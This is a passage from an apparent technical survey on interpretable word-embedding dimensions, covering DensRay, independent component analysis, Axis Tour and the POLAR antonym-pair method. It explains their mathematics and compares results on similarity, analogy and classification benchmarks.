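The rotated vectors still contain everything the originals did, but only the labelled axis has a known meaning, and DensRay isn't designed to make the others readable. Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, went further and gave Word2Vec separate groups of axes for polarity, concreteness, frequency and part of speech, plus a remainder for everything else. For instance, reversing only the sign of *hate*'s value on the polarity axis gives a vector near *love*.

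An axis name taken from a word list also depends on which words are in the list. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) predicted people's emotional ratings of words from GloVe vectors. They reduced the vectors to three directions useful for this prediction and rotated them with varimax. They proved that orthogonal rotation of the three directions does not change the predictions of an ordinary regression. However, the way meaning is divided among the three axes depends on which words the researcher chooses for varimax to simplify, so they advise choosing the words in advance.

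### What dropping the other axes costs

Rotating the vectors to place a labelled property on a few axes preserves distances, but discarding the other axes can change them. For example, the word vectors $(5,0)$ and $(4.8,-1.4)$ are 1.41 apart, but 0.2 apart if we keep just the first axis.

Rothe and colleagues measured how reducing word vectors affects accuracy in sentiment classification. They cut the vectors from 400 dimensions to the 40 or 4 that Densifier had trained on sentiment, then used a neural network to classify texts as positive, negative or neutral.

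| Texts | 400 dimensions | 40 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets | 66.6% | 66.2% | 64.6% |
| Czech film reviews | 80.3% | 80.3% | 77.1% |

Keeping 40 dimensions barely reduced performance and made training more than 20 times faster. Keeping four reduced performance by 2.0 points on the tweets, which was not statistically significant, and by 3.2 on the reviews. The drop on the reviews is real, because the Czech test set had about 9,100 of them. The network also received word scores from sentiment dictionaries, which may have made up for some of what the vectors lost.

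The choice of axes affects how many dimensions are needed. When Rothe and colleagues predicted the sentiment of single words, one Densifier axis did about as well as any larger number. Performance began to fall with fewer than 100 principal components, or with fewer than 200 of the original dimensions in their given order.

Dropping dimensions can even help if the task needs only the labelled property. Rothe and Schütze added word vectors to a program that labels parts of speech. On six kinds of text, the program was 0.1 to 0.4 points more accurate with eight part-of-speech dimensions than with all 300, and it needed 100 gigabytes of memory instead of 500. But it was about as accurate overall without any word vectors, so these results are weak evidence about what the other 292 dimensions contain.

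Solving analogies requires more of the embedding space. Dufter and Schütze used DensRay to find the axis that separates the two sides of an analogy, such as singular and plural, and scored candidate answers by that axis and by cosine similarity. When they left the axis out of the cosine calculation, average precision with fastText fell from 0.60 to 0.53 on one set of analogies and from 0.91 to 0.87 on another. With Word2Vec, it stayed at 0.48 on the first set and fell from 0.88 to 0.85 on the second.

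Dufter and Schütze also removed a gender axis to reduce stereotypes, so in this case the loss was intended. Before the removal, *actress* had a cosine of 0.46 with *woman* and 0.23 with *man*, one of the widest gaps among the occupations they checked. Afterwards, the occupation that leaned most towards *woman* was *lawyer*, with a cosine of 0.27 with *woman* and 0.16 with *man*.

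## Keeping only some independent components

Densifier and DensRay can shorten word vectors by using a list of labelled words to choose which axes to keep. Independent component analysis (ICA) can find readable axes without labels, and several studies have measured how much accuracy remains after dropping or merging some of them.

### Why variance is a poor guide

The usual way to shorten vectors is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the word vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first 100 of 300 principal components preserves as much variance as any 100 axes could. But the direction with the most variance may have little to do with meaning.

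Suppose *dog* is at (5, 1), *hammer* at (5, −1), *stoat* at (−5, 1) and *chisel* at (−5, −1). The first axis has a variance of 25 and separates common words from rare ones, so its top words are an animal and a tool. The second has a variance of 1 and separates animals from tools. Keeping only the axis with the higher variance would therefore discard the one about meaning. Real vectors are somewhat like this. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) note in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* that the top few principal components of their skip-gram vectors reflect word frequency.

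### From principal to independent components

ICA was originally a way to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking in one room. For a matrix $X$ with one word vector per row, it works in three steps:

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting the average vector, so that every dimension has a mean of 0.
2. Whiten them by switching to the principal components and dividing each one by its standard deviation. Every dimension then has a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. In symbols, $Z = XUD^{-1}$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and $D$ holds the standard deviations.
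3. Rotate the whitened vectors to $S = ZR$, choosing the orthogonal matrix $R$ that makes the values on each axis look as little as possible like a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

The third step relies on the central limit theorem. A sum of several independent quantities is usually closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves, so an axis that mixes several themes should be closer to normal than an axis with one theme.

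For example, suppose 18 words have been centred and whitened. *Hot* is at (3, 0), *cold* at (−3, 0), *fast* at (0, 3), *slow* at (0, −3), and the other 14 are at (0, 0). The variance is 1 in every direction, so it can't be used to choose between axes. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, *hot* and *fast* tie for the highest value on the same axis, which makes it harder to interpret. The average fourth power of the values is 9 on the original axes and 4.5 on the rotated ones, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, so the axes that are easier to interpret are also less Gaussian.

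FastICA, the program used in most of these studies, usually replaces the fourth power with $\log\cosh(s)$, which grows much more slowly and so gives extreme values less influence. For each axis it tries to maximise

$$\bigl(\text{E}[\log\cosh(s)] - \text{E}[\log\cosh(g)]\bigr)^2$$

where E is an average, $s$ is a word's value on the axis and $g$ follows a normal distribution.

Whitening changes the cosines between words, unlike the rotation in the third step. In the earlier example, *dog* and *hammer* have a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 5, which moves the words to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and reduces their cosine to 0. This is an improvement here, because the two words had little in common except being frequent. In real vectors, though, some high-variance directions carry useful information, and whitening gives them no more weight than directions that may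 be mostly noise.

### How readable the components are

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on an English corpus of 17 million words. ICA leaves the order and sign of the axes arbitrary, so they chose each axis's sign to make its skewness positive. Skewness is the average cube of the values, and it is large when a few words have extreme values on one side. They then scaled every word's vector to length 1 and named each axis after its top word. *Ferrari* has high values on the axes [cars] and [italian], *kurosawa* on [film] and [japanese], and *sushi* on [japanese] and [dishes].

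They also calculated the distance ratio using ordinary distances between whitened vectors instead of cosine distances. It was 1.04 for the original axes after whitening, 1.13 for principal components, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for independent components. The comparison is fair because the distances between words are the same in all four versions.

The gap between varimax and ICA is a little surprising, because varimax on whitened vectors maximises the fourth powers of the values, which is also a way to find non-Gaussian axes. The difference may come from ICA's log cosh measure, which gives less weight to extreme values, or from how long the programs ran. When Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped ICA after 100 iterations instead of 10,000, its ratio was only 1.42.

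Musil and Mareček ran the word intrusion test with both people and language models in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022, final version 2024). They trained 512-dimensional Word2Vec vectors on a corpus of mostly news and tested both ends of every dimension, giving 1,024 questions. Three people saw the four most extreme words and an intruder. GPT-3.5 saw an intruder and four words drawn at random from the 20 most extreme, and had to answer with one word. It tended to pick words in certain positions, so they asked each question five times with the words rotated and required at least three correct answers. They also tried GPT-4 on fewer examples.

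| Vectors | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 31.0% | 28.5% | 26.7% |
| Principal components | not tested | 26.7% | not tested |
| Independent components | 41.6% | 45.6% | 51.2% |

Independent components were easier to read than the original dimensions, by about 11 points for people, 17 for GPT-3.5 and 25 for GPT-4. Musil and Mareček compare only these totals, not the answers to individual questions, so the people and the models may have succeeded on different components. The test therefore supports using a language model to rank methods, but it doesn't show that a model can identify which dimensions a person would understand.

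The 42% score is not directly comparable to SPINE's 75% because the tests differ. Musil and Mareček found that independent components usually have a theme at only one end. In about 70% of the components, more than 70% of the component's strongest words lie on the same side. If every component had one perfectly readable end and people guessed at the other, the score would be about 60%.

The themes can be as specific as the surnames of famous people called David, including *Copperfield, Beckham* and *Letterman*. Multiplying each word's values on two components helps find words that combine their themes. In vectors trained on fiction, *growl, barking* and *purr* had the highest products for a sound component and an animal component.

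As with SPINE, many ICA axes change from one run to the next. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on the same fastText vectors and grouped the components that recurred. Only 118 of 300 English groups passed their reliability threshold, as did 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. This instability is a reason to drop the less reliable axes even when there is no need for shorter vectors.

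### Keeping a few values per word

If a word's meaning depends on a few readable axes, most of the other values in its vector should be unnecessary. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this in much the same way as Guillot and colleagues did with SPINE. They kept the $k$ largest absolute values in each word's vector, with their signs, and set the rest to zero. Different words keep different axes, so the vectors still have 300 positions.

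The table gives averages over 14 kinds of analogy and six word similarity lists, all with whitened vectors. An analogy counts as correct if the right word is among the ten nearest, which is more lenient than the usual rule. The similarity scores are Spearman correlations.

| Test | Values kept | Original axes | Principal components | Varimax | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
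| Analogy | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Analogy | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Analogy | 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Similarity | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Similarity | 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Similarity | 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With independent components, 100 values per word keep nearly all of the accuracy. Ten values keep about 69% of the analogy score and 80% of the similarity score, compared with 24% and 44% for principal components. Axes that are more readable by the distance ratio lose less accuracy at ten values, but the choice of axes hardly matters at 100.

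Scores fall much more on some tests than on others. With ten values per word, the score on capitals of well-known countries falls only from 0.97 to 0.90, and the correlation on WordSim-353 from 0.71 to 0.66. But the score on past tenses falls from 0.40 to 0.17, and the correlation on SimLex-999 from 0.26 to 0.14. A few topical axes are probably enough to place *Athens* among capitals and Greek things, while grammar and strict similarity depend on many small values.

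Whitening also lowers the scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the experiment with centred vectors that they had rotated but not whitened. With all 300 values, the analogy score was 0.62, compared with 0.54 after whitening, and the similarity score was 0.48, compared with 0.45. When they applied the ICA rotation to the unwhitened vectors and kept 100 values, the scores were 0.58 and 0.47. Whitening therefore lowered the analogy score by 0.08, twice as much as discarding two thirds of the values did. Without whitening, however, the dimensions are no longer the independent components, and different words may rank highest on them.

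Musil and Mareček expected ICA to leave downstream results unchanged because it is a linear transformation. This holds for a linear classifier that can choose any weights without a penalty, but not for tests based on cosines, as the drop from 0.62 to 0.54 shows.

### Merging neighbouring axes

Shortened vectors have to use the same axes for every word. This makes dropping axes from a readable basis risky, because each axis has its own theme and words about a dropped theme lose most of what distinguishes them. In *Axis Tour*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2024) avoided this by merging axes with related themes.

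They first gave each axis a vector, the average of its top 100 words. They then looked for the order of axes with the largest sum of cosines between adjacent axis vectors, so that neighbours would be as similar as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and it takes about a second with 300 axes. In GloVe, one stretch of the order runs from Serbia and Croatia through Russia, the Czech Republic, Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English counties and then football leagues. The average cosine between neighbours was 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the axes were ordered by skewness.

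To reduce 300 dimensions to 100, the program cuts the tour into 100 groups of three and replaces each group $I$ with one weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{\ell \in I} \frac{\gamma_\ell^{1/3}}{\sqrt{\sum_{m \in I}\gamma_m^{2/3}}}\; t_\ell$$

Here $t_\ell$ is the word's value on axis $\ell$, and $\gamma_\ell$ is the skewness of that axis. Axes with a few standout words count for more. If three neighbours have skewness 8, 1 and 1, the cube roots are 2, 1 and 1, and the weights are 0.82, 0.41 and 0.41.

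The comparison below uses GloVe. The PCA rows keep the components with the most variance, and the ICA rows keep those with the greatest skewness. The analogy scores here require the nearest word to be correct. The grouping column averages scores from six tests in which a program clusters words by category. Each score is the share of words that belong to their cluster's largest category. The scores for the original vectors come from *SCDTour* (Aida and Bollegala, 2025).

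| Vectors | Dimensions | Analogy | Similarity | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 300 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| PCA | 100 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ICA | 100 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Axis Tour | 100 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| PCA | 20 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| ICA | 20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Axis Tour | 20 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| PCA | 5 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| ICA | 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
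| Axis Tour | 5 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

At 100 dimensions, Axis Tour scores 0.04 to 0.06 below the original vectors. At 20, it keeps most of the similarity and grouping scores but almost none of the analogy score. Simply dropping independent components does worse than PCA on every test where the scores differ, so readable axes don't prevent a loss of accuracy when whole axes are removed. Aida and Bollegala report mostly similar figures for PCA and ICA, but their analogy scores at 100 dimensions are lower (0.39 and 0.35 respectively), which would give Axis Tour a clearer lead.

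Merging the axes may matter more than ordering them by meaning. When Yamagiwa and colleagues merged axes in random order with the same formula, the resulting vectors beat PCA on word similarity. On analogies, these vectors were slightly ahead of both PCA and Axis Tour at 50 and 100 dimensions. Axis Tour was as good or better in most other cases. With Word2Vec in place of GloVe, PCA remained a strong competitor on analogies and grouping. None of these experiments covers text classification or noun phrase bracketing, where a trained classifier could reweight the merged axes.

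Merging axes can also undo the readability that ICA provided. Aida and Bollegala studied words whose meanings changed over time, using 200-dimensional skip-gram vectors from an older and a newer collection of English texts. *Graft*, for instance, moved from horticulture to surgery. At 100 dimensions, Axis Tour's ordering still gave axes for both senses, one with *tree, sycamore, pear* and the other with *inflammation, intestinal, pulmonary*. At 20, the plant sense had no clear axis. Aida and Bollegala recovered it by also considering how much each axis helps detect changes in meaning. At five dimensions, no method gave coherent axes, probably because each axis had to combine dozens of unrelated themes.

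They also ran the intrusion test with Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as judges, and found their merged axes about as readable as independent components. They used no human judges, so this result depends on the models ranking methods as people would.

### Independent components in newer models

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applied the same steps to text embeddings from much larger models, using ICA and then listing the words with extreme values on the most prominent component. On an English–Finnish translation task, the list included words related to Finnish and translation, but on two other datasets the words had no clear theme.

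In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Standard FastICA converged in only two of GPT-2's 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length 1 first, and accepting a result once most components had stabilised, raised this to ten. They also tested how well a small number of components can identify a concept, a task closer to text classification than analogies are. Independent components consistently beat principal components and were competitive with sparse autoencoders, which have far more dimensions to choose from. Liu and Han conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better guide than variance to which directions are interpretable.

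## Replacing the dimensions with antonym pairs: the POLAR method

After independent component analysis, a person still has to name each axis by looking at its top words. POLAR's dimensions have names from the start because Mathew and colleagues built each one from a pair of opposites, such as *hot* and *cold*. A word's value on a dimension places it between the two opposites. The method works on any pretrained word vectors, without the original text or further training.

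Faruqui and Dyer's hand-built vectors also had a name for every dimension, but their content came from dictionaries and other databases. POLAR's only outside input is a list of antonym pairs, and it computes each word's values from existing Word2Vec or GloVe vectors. This makes it much easier to attribute a difference in accuracy between POLAR and the original vectors to the change of dimensions.

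### The semantic differential

The idea behind POLAR comes from psychology. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and other researchers asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as warm–cold or soft–hard, a technique they called the semantic differential. A person might place *snow* near the cold end of the first scale and the soft end of the second. A word's ratings on several dozen scales form a kind of word vector with readable dimensions.

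Ratings on different scales overlap a great deal. As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, three factors capture most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers found the same three factors in many countries.

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for a similar structure in the tables of word vectors that large language models use as their first step. They took ratings of 301 words on 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. For each scale, they averaged the vector differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites to get a direction, then measured where each word lay along it. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlation between these positions and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Differences between the vectors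 of opposites therefore carry meanings that people recognise.

The directions also overlapped, though less than the human ratings did. Three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance across the 28 scales; they would have accounted for about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. So a list of more than a thousand antonym pairs probably contains a lot of repetition.

### From pairs of opposites to a new vector

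POLAR computes a word's new vector in three steps:

1. For each pair of opposites, subtract one word's vector from the other's. The result is an antonym direction, for example $a_1 = v_{\text{hot}} - v_{\text{cold}}$.
2. Put the $N$ directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, which has 300 rows and $N$ columns.
3. For a word with the original vector $x$, find $N$ values $e_1, \ldots, e_N$ that rebuild $x$ from the antonym directions:

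$$x = e_1a_1 + e_2a_2 + \cdots + e_Na_N = Ae$$

The list $e$ is the word's new vector. If there are exactly 300 directions and none is a combination of the others, only one list of values rebuilds $x$ exactly. With fewer directions there is usually no exact solution, and with more there are infinitely many. Mathew and colleagues handled all three cases with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $A^{+}$, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that have none. The product $e = A^{+}x$ is the list that rebuilds $x$ as closely as possible. If several lists do this equally well, it is the one whose values have the smallest sum of squares.

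For example, suppose the original vectors have only two numbers, and *hot* minus *cold* is (1, 0), *soft* minus *hard* is (0, 1), and *good* minus *bad* is (1, 1). A word at (3, 0) is three times the first direction, so its new values could be (3, 0, 0). The pseudoinverse instead gives (2, −1, 1), which is a shorter vector, with length 2.45 rather than 3. It also rebuilds the word, because 2(1, 0) − (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 0).

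### Accuracy with all 1,468 pairs

The full list has 1,468 pairs of opposites, so each POLAR vector has 1,468 numbers. Mathew and colleagues compared these vectors with the originals on the usual tasks. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except those for WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, which are Spearman correlations multiplied by 100.

| Source vectors | Test | Original | POLAR | Change in points | Relative change |
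|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Sports news | 94.7 | 92.2 | −2.5 | −2.6% |
| Word2Vec | Religion news | 81.2 | 84.9 | +3.7 | +4.6% |
| Word2Vec | Computer news | 73.7 | 71.7 | −2.0 | −2.7% |
| Word2Vec | Question type | 95.4 | 95.8 | +0.4 | +0.4% |
| Word2Vec | Noun phrase bracketing | 79.2 | 76.1 | −3.1 | −3.9% |
| Word2Vec | Word analogy | 74.0 | 70.4 | −3.6 | −4.9% |
| Word2Vec | WordSim-353 | 70.0 | 64.3 | −5.7 | −8.1% |
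| GloVe | Noun phrase bracketing | 76.4 | 75.7 | −0.7 | −0.9% |
| GloVe | SimLex-999 | 37.4 | 45.5 | +8.1 | +21.7% |

The percentages in the POLAR paper are relative changes, as in the last column. Using relative rather than absolute changes makes little difference for sports news, but the 8-point gain on SimLex-999 looks much larger when reported as 22%.

On the three news tasks, the Word2Vec version got about 20 fewer sports articles right, 27 more religion articles and 16 fewer computer articles, a net loss of nine out of 2,290. The question task changed by only two questions. The bracketing loss was larger, at roughly 70 of the 2,227 phrases, which is more than chance would often produce. The analogy loss of about 700 questions is certainly not due to chance.

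Mathew and colleagues say their vectors perform comparably to the originals. That seems fair for text classification, but it is generous for the Word2Vec-based vectors on analogies and WordSim-353, the tests that don't use a trained classifier.

### Why a classifier loses so little

The text classification results are what one would expect from linear algebra. The argument for this is not from the POLAR paper, but it requires only the definition of the method.

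Suppose the antonym directions span all 300 dimensions, meaning that some combination of them can reach any point in the space. With 1,468 directions this is almost certain, since it fails only if there is some direction along which no pair of opposites differs at all. The pseudoinverse then has a simple formula:

$$A^{+} = A^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

Multiplying the new vector by $A$ gives back the original:

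$$Ae = AA^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}x = x$$

The 1,468 new numbers therefore contain everything the 300 old ones did. A linear classifier can also use all of it. If it gives a word the score $\theta \cdot x$ with the original vectors, then

$$\theta \cdot x = \theta \cdot (Ae) = (A^{\top}\theta) \cdot e$$

so the weights $A^{\top}\theta$ on the POLAR vector give the same score. Averaging the words of a text makes no difference, because the average of the POLAR vectors is the POLAR vector of the average. The same holds for bracketing in this study, where the input was the average of the three words.

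The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Because POLAR multiplies every word vector by the same matrix, a linear classifier can't make any distinction with the new vectors that it couldn't make with the originals, even though the new ones have almost five times as many dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues' sparse codes don't have this limit because they are a nonlinear function of the original vectors.

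This equivalence still holds if each dimension is scaled to the same variance, because a classifier can adjust its weights to match. Scaling each word's POLAR vector to length 1 would break it, since that changes how much each word contributes to the average of a text.

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, make the same argument for linear transformations in general and test it on sentence similarity. One of their systems took the cosine between the averaged vectors of two sentences. The other was a neural network that learned from examples and could adjust to the transformed vectors. A transformation that exaggerated the strongest directions in GloVe lowered the cosine system's score by 18.2 points and the network's by only 3.7. They give several practical reasons why the network's score still fell, including regularisation,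 the scaling of vector lengths and the difficulty of finding the best weights.

### What changes for a classifier

If a linear classifier could do equally well with either set of vectors, the 3.1 points that Word2Vec lost on bracketing must come from how the classifier learns its weights, not from missing information.

Regularisation is one possible cause. With an L2 penalty, the weights $\theta$ cost $\theta^{\top}\theta$ on the original vectors. The cheapest weights that do the same job on POLAR vectors are $A^{\top}\theta$, and they cost

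$$\lVert A^{\top}\theta \rVert^2 = \theta^{\top}AA^{\top}\theta$$

In the example with three pairs, the weights (0.71, 0.71) incur a penalty of 1 on the original vectors and 3 on the POLAR vectors, while (0.71, −0.71) incur a penalty of 1 on both. The first set of weights runs along the direction in which *good* and *bad* differ, and the other two pairs partly share that direction. POLAR therefore increases a classifier's relative penalty for relying on properties that separate many pairs of opposites. The penalty matters less as the number of training examples grows, so this effect should be largest on small datasets.

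Nonlinear classifiers can gain or lose accuracy for other reasons. POLAR changes the distances between texts, which affects a support vector machine with the RBF kernel. Decision trees and random forests can choose each split from 1,468 axes instead of 300, and each split uses one pair of opposites. That could help if a task depends on one of the pairs. But many of the axes overlap, and having more of them also makes a tree more likely to pick one that fits the training texts by chance.

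### What changes for cosines

On similarity tests, no classifier can adjust to the new vectors. For two words with the original vectors $x$ and $y$, the dot product of their POLAR vectors is

$$(A^{+}x)\cdot(A^{+}y) = x^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}AA^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}y = x^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}y$$

The original dot product is $x^{\top}y$. The matrix in the middle reweights the space, shrinking the directions along which many opposites differ and stretching those along which few do. In the example, two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Their POLAR vectors are (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.33), with a cosine of −0.5. The cosine falls because POLAR shrinks the direction (1, 1), which the two words have in common.

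This looks a lot like whitening, which gives all directions the same variance. If the pairs were random words instead of opposites, $AA^{\top}$ would be close to a multiple of the vocabulary's covariance matrix, because the difference between two random words varies most along the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. POLAR vectors would then have almost the same cosines as whitened vectors, except that whitening also subtracts the average vector. But real opposites usually share a topic, as *hot* and *cold* do, so POLAR probably stretches the topical directions more than whitening would.

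### Whether reweighting explains the GloVe gains

POLAR adds no information about individual words, so its gain of 8.1 points on SimLex-999 has to come from reweighting what the GloVe vectors already contain. It is unclear whether the antonym pairs matter or whether a reweighting without them would do as well.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) explains that any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can transform the word vectors without changing the fit to the training text, as long as its inverse transforms the context vectors. Most such matrices change the cosines, so countless sets of vectors fit the text equally well but get different similarity scores. With 300 dimensions, specifying which set a program ended up with takes 45,149 numbers. POLAR's cosines are the same as those of one such set, $(AA^{\top})^{-1/2}x$,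 which has only 300 numbers per word.

Carrington and colleagues also measured how far the scores can move by giving each of the 300 dimensions its own weight and tuning the weights on the test lists themselves. GloVe's correlation on SimLex-999 rose from 0.37 to 0.56, and Word2Vec's on WordSim-353 from 0.70 to 0.80. Tuning 300 weights on 353 word pairs gives no evidence about other words, but it shows that similarity scores depend only weakly on the information in the vectors. Random weights usually lowered the scores, so POLAR's gain on GloVe needs an explanation beyond the change in weights.

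Whitening is the obvious candidate, and three studies have measured the effect of whitening or a close variant without using antonyms. Carrington and colleagues required the word vectors to have equal strength in every direction, which amounts to whitening without subtracting the average. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, used a version of whitening that moves the vectors as little as possible. Artetxe and colleagues multiplied each principal direction by a power of its strength and looked for the best power. A power of 0 leaves the cosines unchanged, and −0.5 makes all directions equally strong. The best values for SimLex-999 were −0.85 with GloVe and −0.70 with Word2Vec, so the originally weakest directions ended up with the most influence.

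The table gives Spearman correlations multiplied by 100. MEN is a list of 3,000 word pairs with ratings of relatedness.

| Study | Word list | GloVe, before | GloVe, after | Word2Vec, before | Word2Vec, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrington and colleagues | WordSim-353 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Carrington and colleagues | SimLex-999 | 37.1 | 40.2 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Ono and colleagues | WordSim-353 | 47.7 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 66.1 |
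| Ono and colleagues | SimLex-999 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 46.9 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | SimLex-999 | 40.7 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | MEN | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Methods that use no antonyms raise GloVe's SimLex-999 score by 3.1 to 10.8 points, and POLAR raises it by 8.1. On WordSim-353, Word2Vec's score falls from 70.0 to 64.5 with Carrington and colleagues' constraint and to 64.3 with POLAR. Reweighting therefore seems to explain most of POLAR's effect on word-similarity scores, and the antonyms may contribute little. The studies used different GloVe vectors, though, so their gains aren't strictly comparable. A cleaner test would be to run POLAR with random word pairs instead of antonyms and see whether GloVe gains as much.

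GloVe probably benefits more because its vectors tend more strongly to point in the same direction. Ono and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.19 between randomly chosen GloVe vectors, compared with 0.06 for Word2Vec. When most vectors share a direction, part of every cosine reflects that direction rather than the two words being compared. In GPT-2, an older language model, the average cosine was 0.997, and whitening raised the correlation on WordSim-353 from 0.26 to 0.62.

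Sentence similarity follows the same pattern. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, found that ordinary whitening raised GloVe's score from 46.2 to 52.2 and lowered Word2Vec's slightly, from 57.0 to 56.0. Ordinary whitening counts every word in the vocabulary equally, and most of those words are rare. When Yokoi and colleagues weighted each word by how often people use it, both scores rose to almost 67. Antonym lists consist largely of everyday words, so POLAR's reweighting depends mainly on how common words differ. This might help explain why POLAR gained more on SimLex-999 than Carrington and colleagues' constraint did, but that is a guess.

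The analogy results are broadly consistent with this explanation. Artetxe and colleagues found that weakening the strongest directions improves accuracy on analogies about meaning but lowers it on those about grammar. With Word2Vec, the best power was −0.65 for meaning and 0.10 for grammar. More than half of the analogy questions are about grammar, so such a reweighting could easily lower the overall score, as POLAR did. Yamagiwa and colleagues' whitened vectors also lost accuracy on analogies.

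A better similarity score need not lead to better classification. *Just Rank* (2022) tested a related treatment of word vectors that removes their average and their few strongest directions. The treatment improved similarity scores a lot, but it had no obvious effect on downstream tasks or even harmed performance. GloVe with POLAR showed a similar pattern, gaining 8.1 points on SimLex-999 and losing 0.7 on bracketing.

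### What a value on one pair means

A natural way to place a word between *hot* and *cold* would be to project it onto the line that joins them, which means taking the dot product $a_i \cdot x$. POLAR's value is different:

$$e_i = a_i^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}x$$

The POLAR value for *hot–cold* is the weight on *hot* minus *cold* in the shortest vector of weights that rebuilds the word from the antonym pairs, so it depends on which other pairs are on the list. In the earlier example, the word at (3, 0) is at right angles to *soft* minus *hard*, so its projection on that pair is 0. Its POLAR value for the pair is −1, because that weight cancels the part of *good* minus *bad* that lies along *soft* minus *hard*. Without the pair *good–bad*, the value would be 0, so the −1 does not mean that the word is fairly hard.

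The overlap between pairs also spreads each contrast over many dimensions. The POLAR vectors of *hot* and *cold* differ by $A^{+}a_1$. On the *hot–cold* dimension itself, the difference is

$$h_1 = a_1^{\top}(AA^{\top})^{-1}a_1$$

which is always between 0 and 1. With exactly 300 independent pairs, $h$ is 1 for every pair, so *hot* and *cold* differ by 1 on their own dimension and by nothing on any other. With more pairs, the values of $h$ still add up to 300, and their average over 1,468 pairs is only 0.20. The squared distance between the two POLAR vectors is also $h$, so a pair's own dimension accounts for $h^2/h = h$ of it. On average, then, about 80% of the squared distance between two opposites lies on dimensions named after other pairs. Adding pairs gives the reader more names but makes each dimension less specific.

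There is some evidence that plain projections agree better with human ratings. The formula for $e_i$ is equivalent to whitening the word vector and the antonym direction, with $AA^{\top}$ in place of the covariance matrix, and then projecting one onto the other. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened vectors from language models before projecting words onto antonym directions, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that the overlap between scales such as *soft–hard* and *kind–cruel* reflects how people think, and that whitening removes some of it. Their models were much newer than Word2Vec and GloVe, and they averaged ten antonym pairs per scale, so the drop for POLAR may be larger or smaller.

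The dimension names can also be ambiguous. *Hard* is the opposite of both *soft* and *easy*, and Word2Vec and GloVe mix the two senses in a single vector. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) separates word senses and extends the method to language models that give a word a different vector in each context.

### The human test

POLAR's evaluation needs to test whether the names of its dimensions suit the words. A standard intrusion test would make little sense, because the dimensions are already named. For each of 100 words, Mathew and colleagues took the five antonym pairs with the largest absolute values and mixed them with five pairs drawn at random from the bottom half of the word's ranking. They then asked three annotators to pick the five pairs that best described the word.

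POLAR's top pair was among the annotators' choices 87.6% of the time. Five pairs picked at random from the ten would include it 50% of the time. With 100 words, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the largest values in a POLAR vector tend to belong to pairs that people find relevant.

However, the test was easy because the distractors came from the bottom half of the ranking, where pairs have small values and often have nothing to do with the word. People can tell a relevant pair from an irrelevant one even if the order near the top is wrong, so the test would not reveal if a word's best description were the pair in 40th place. Distractors from places 6 to 50 would have been a much stricter check, like the harder intruders that Bourgeade and colleagues used.

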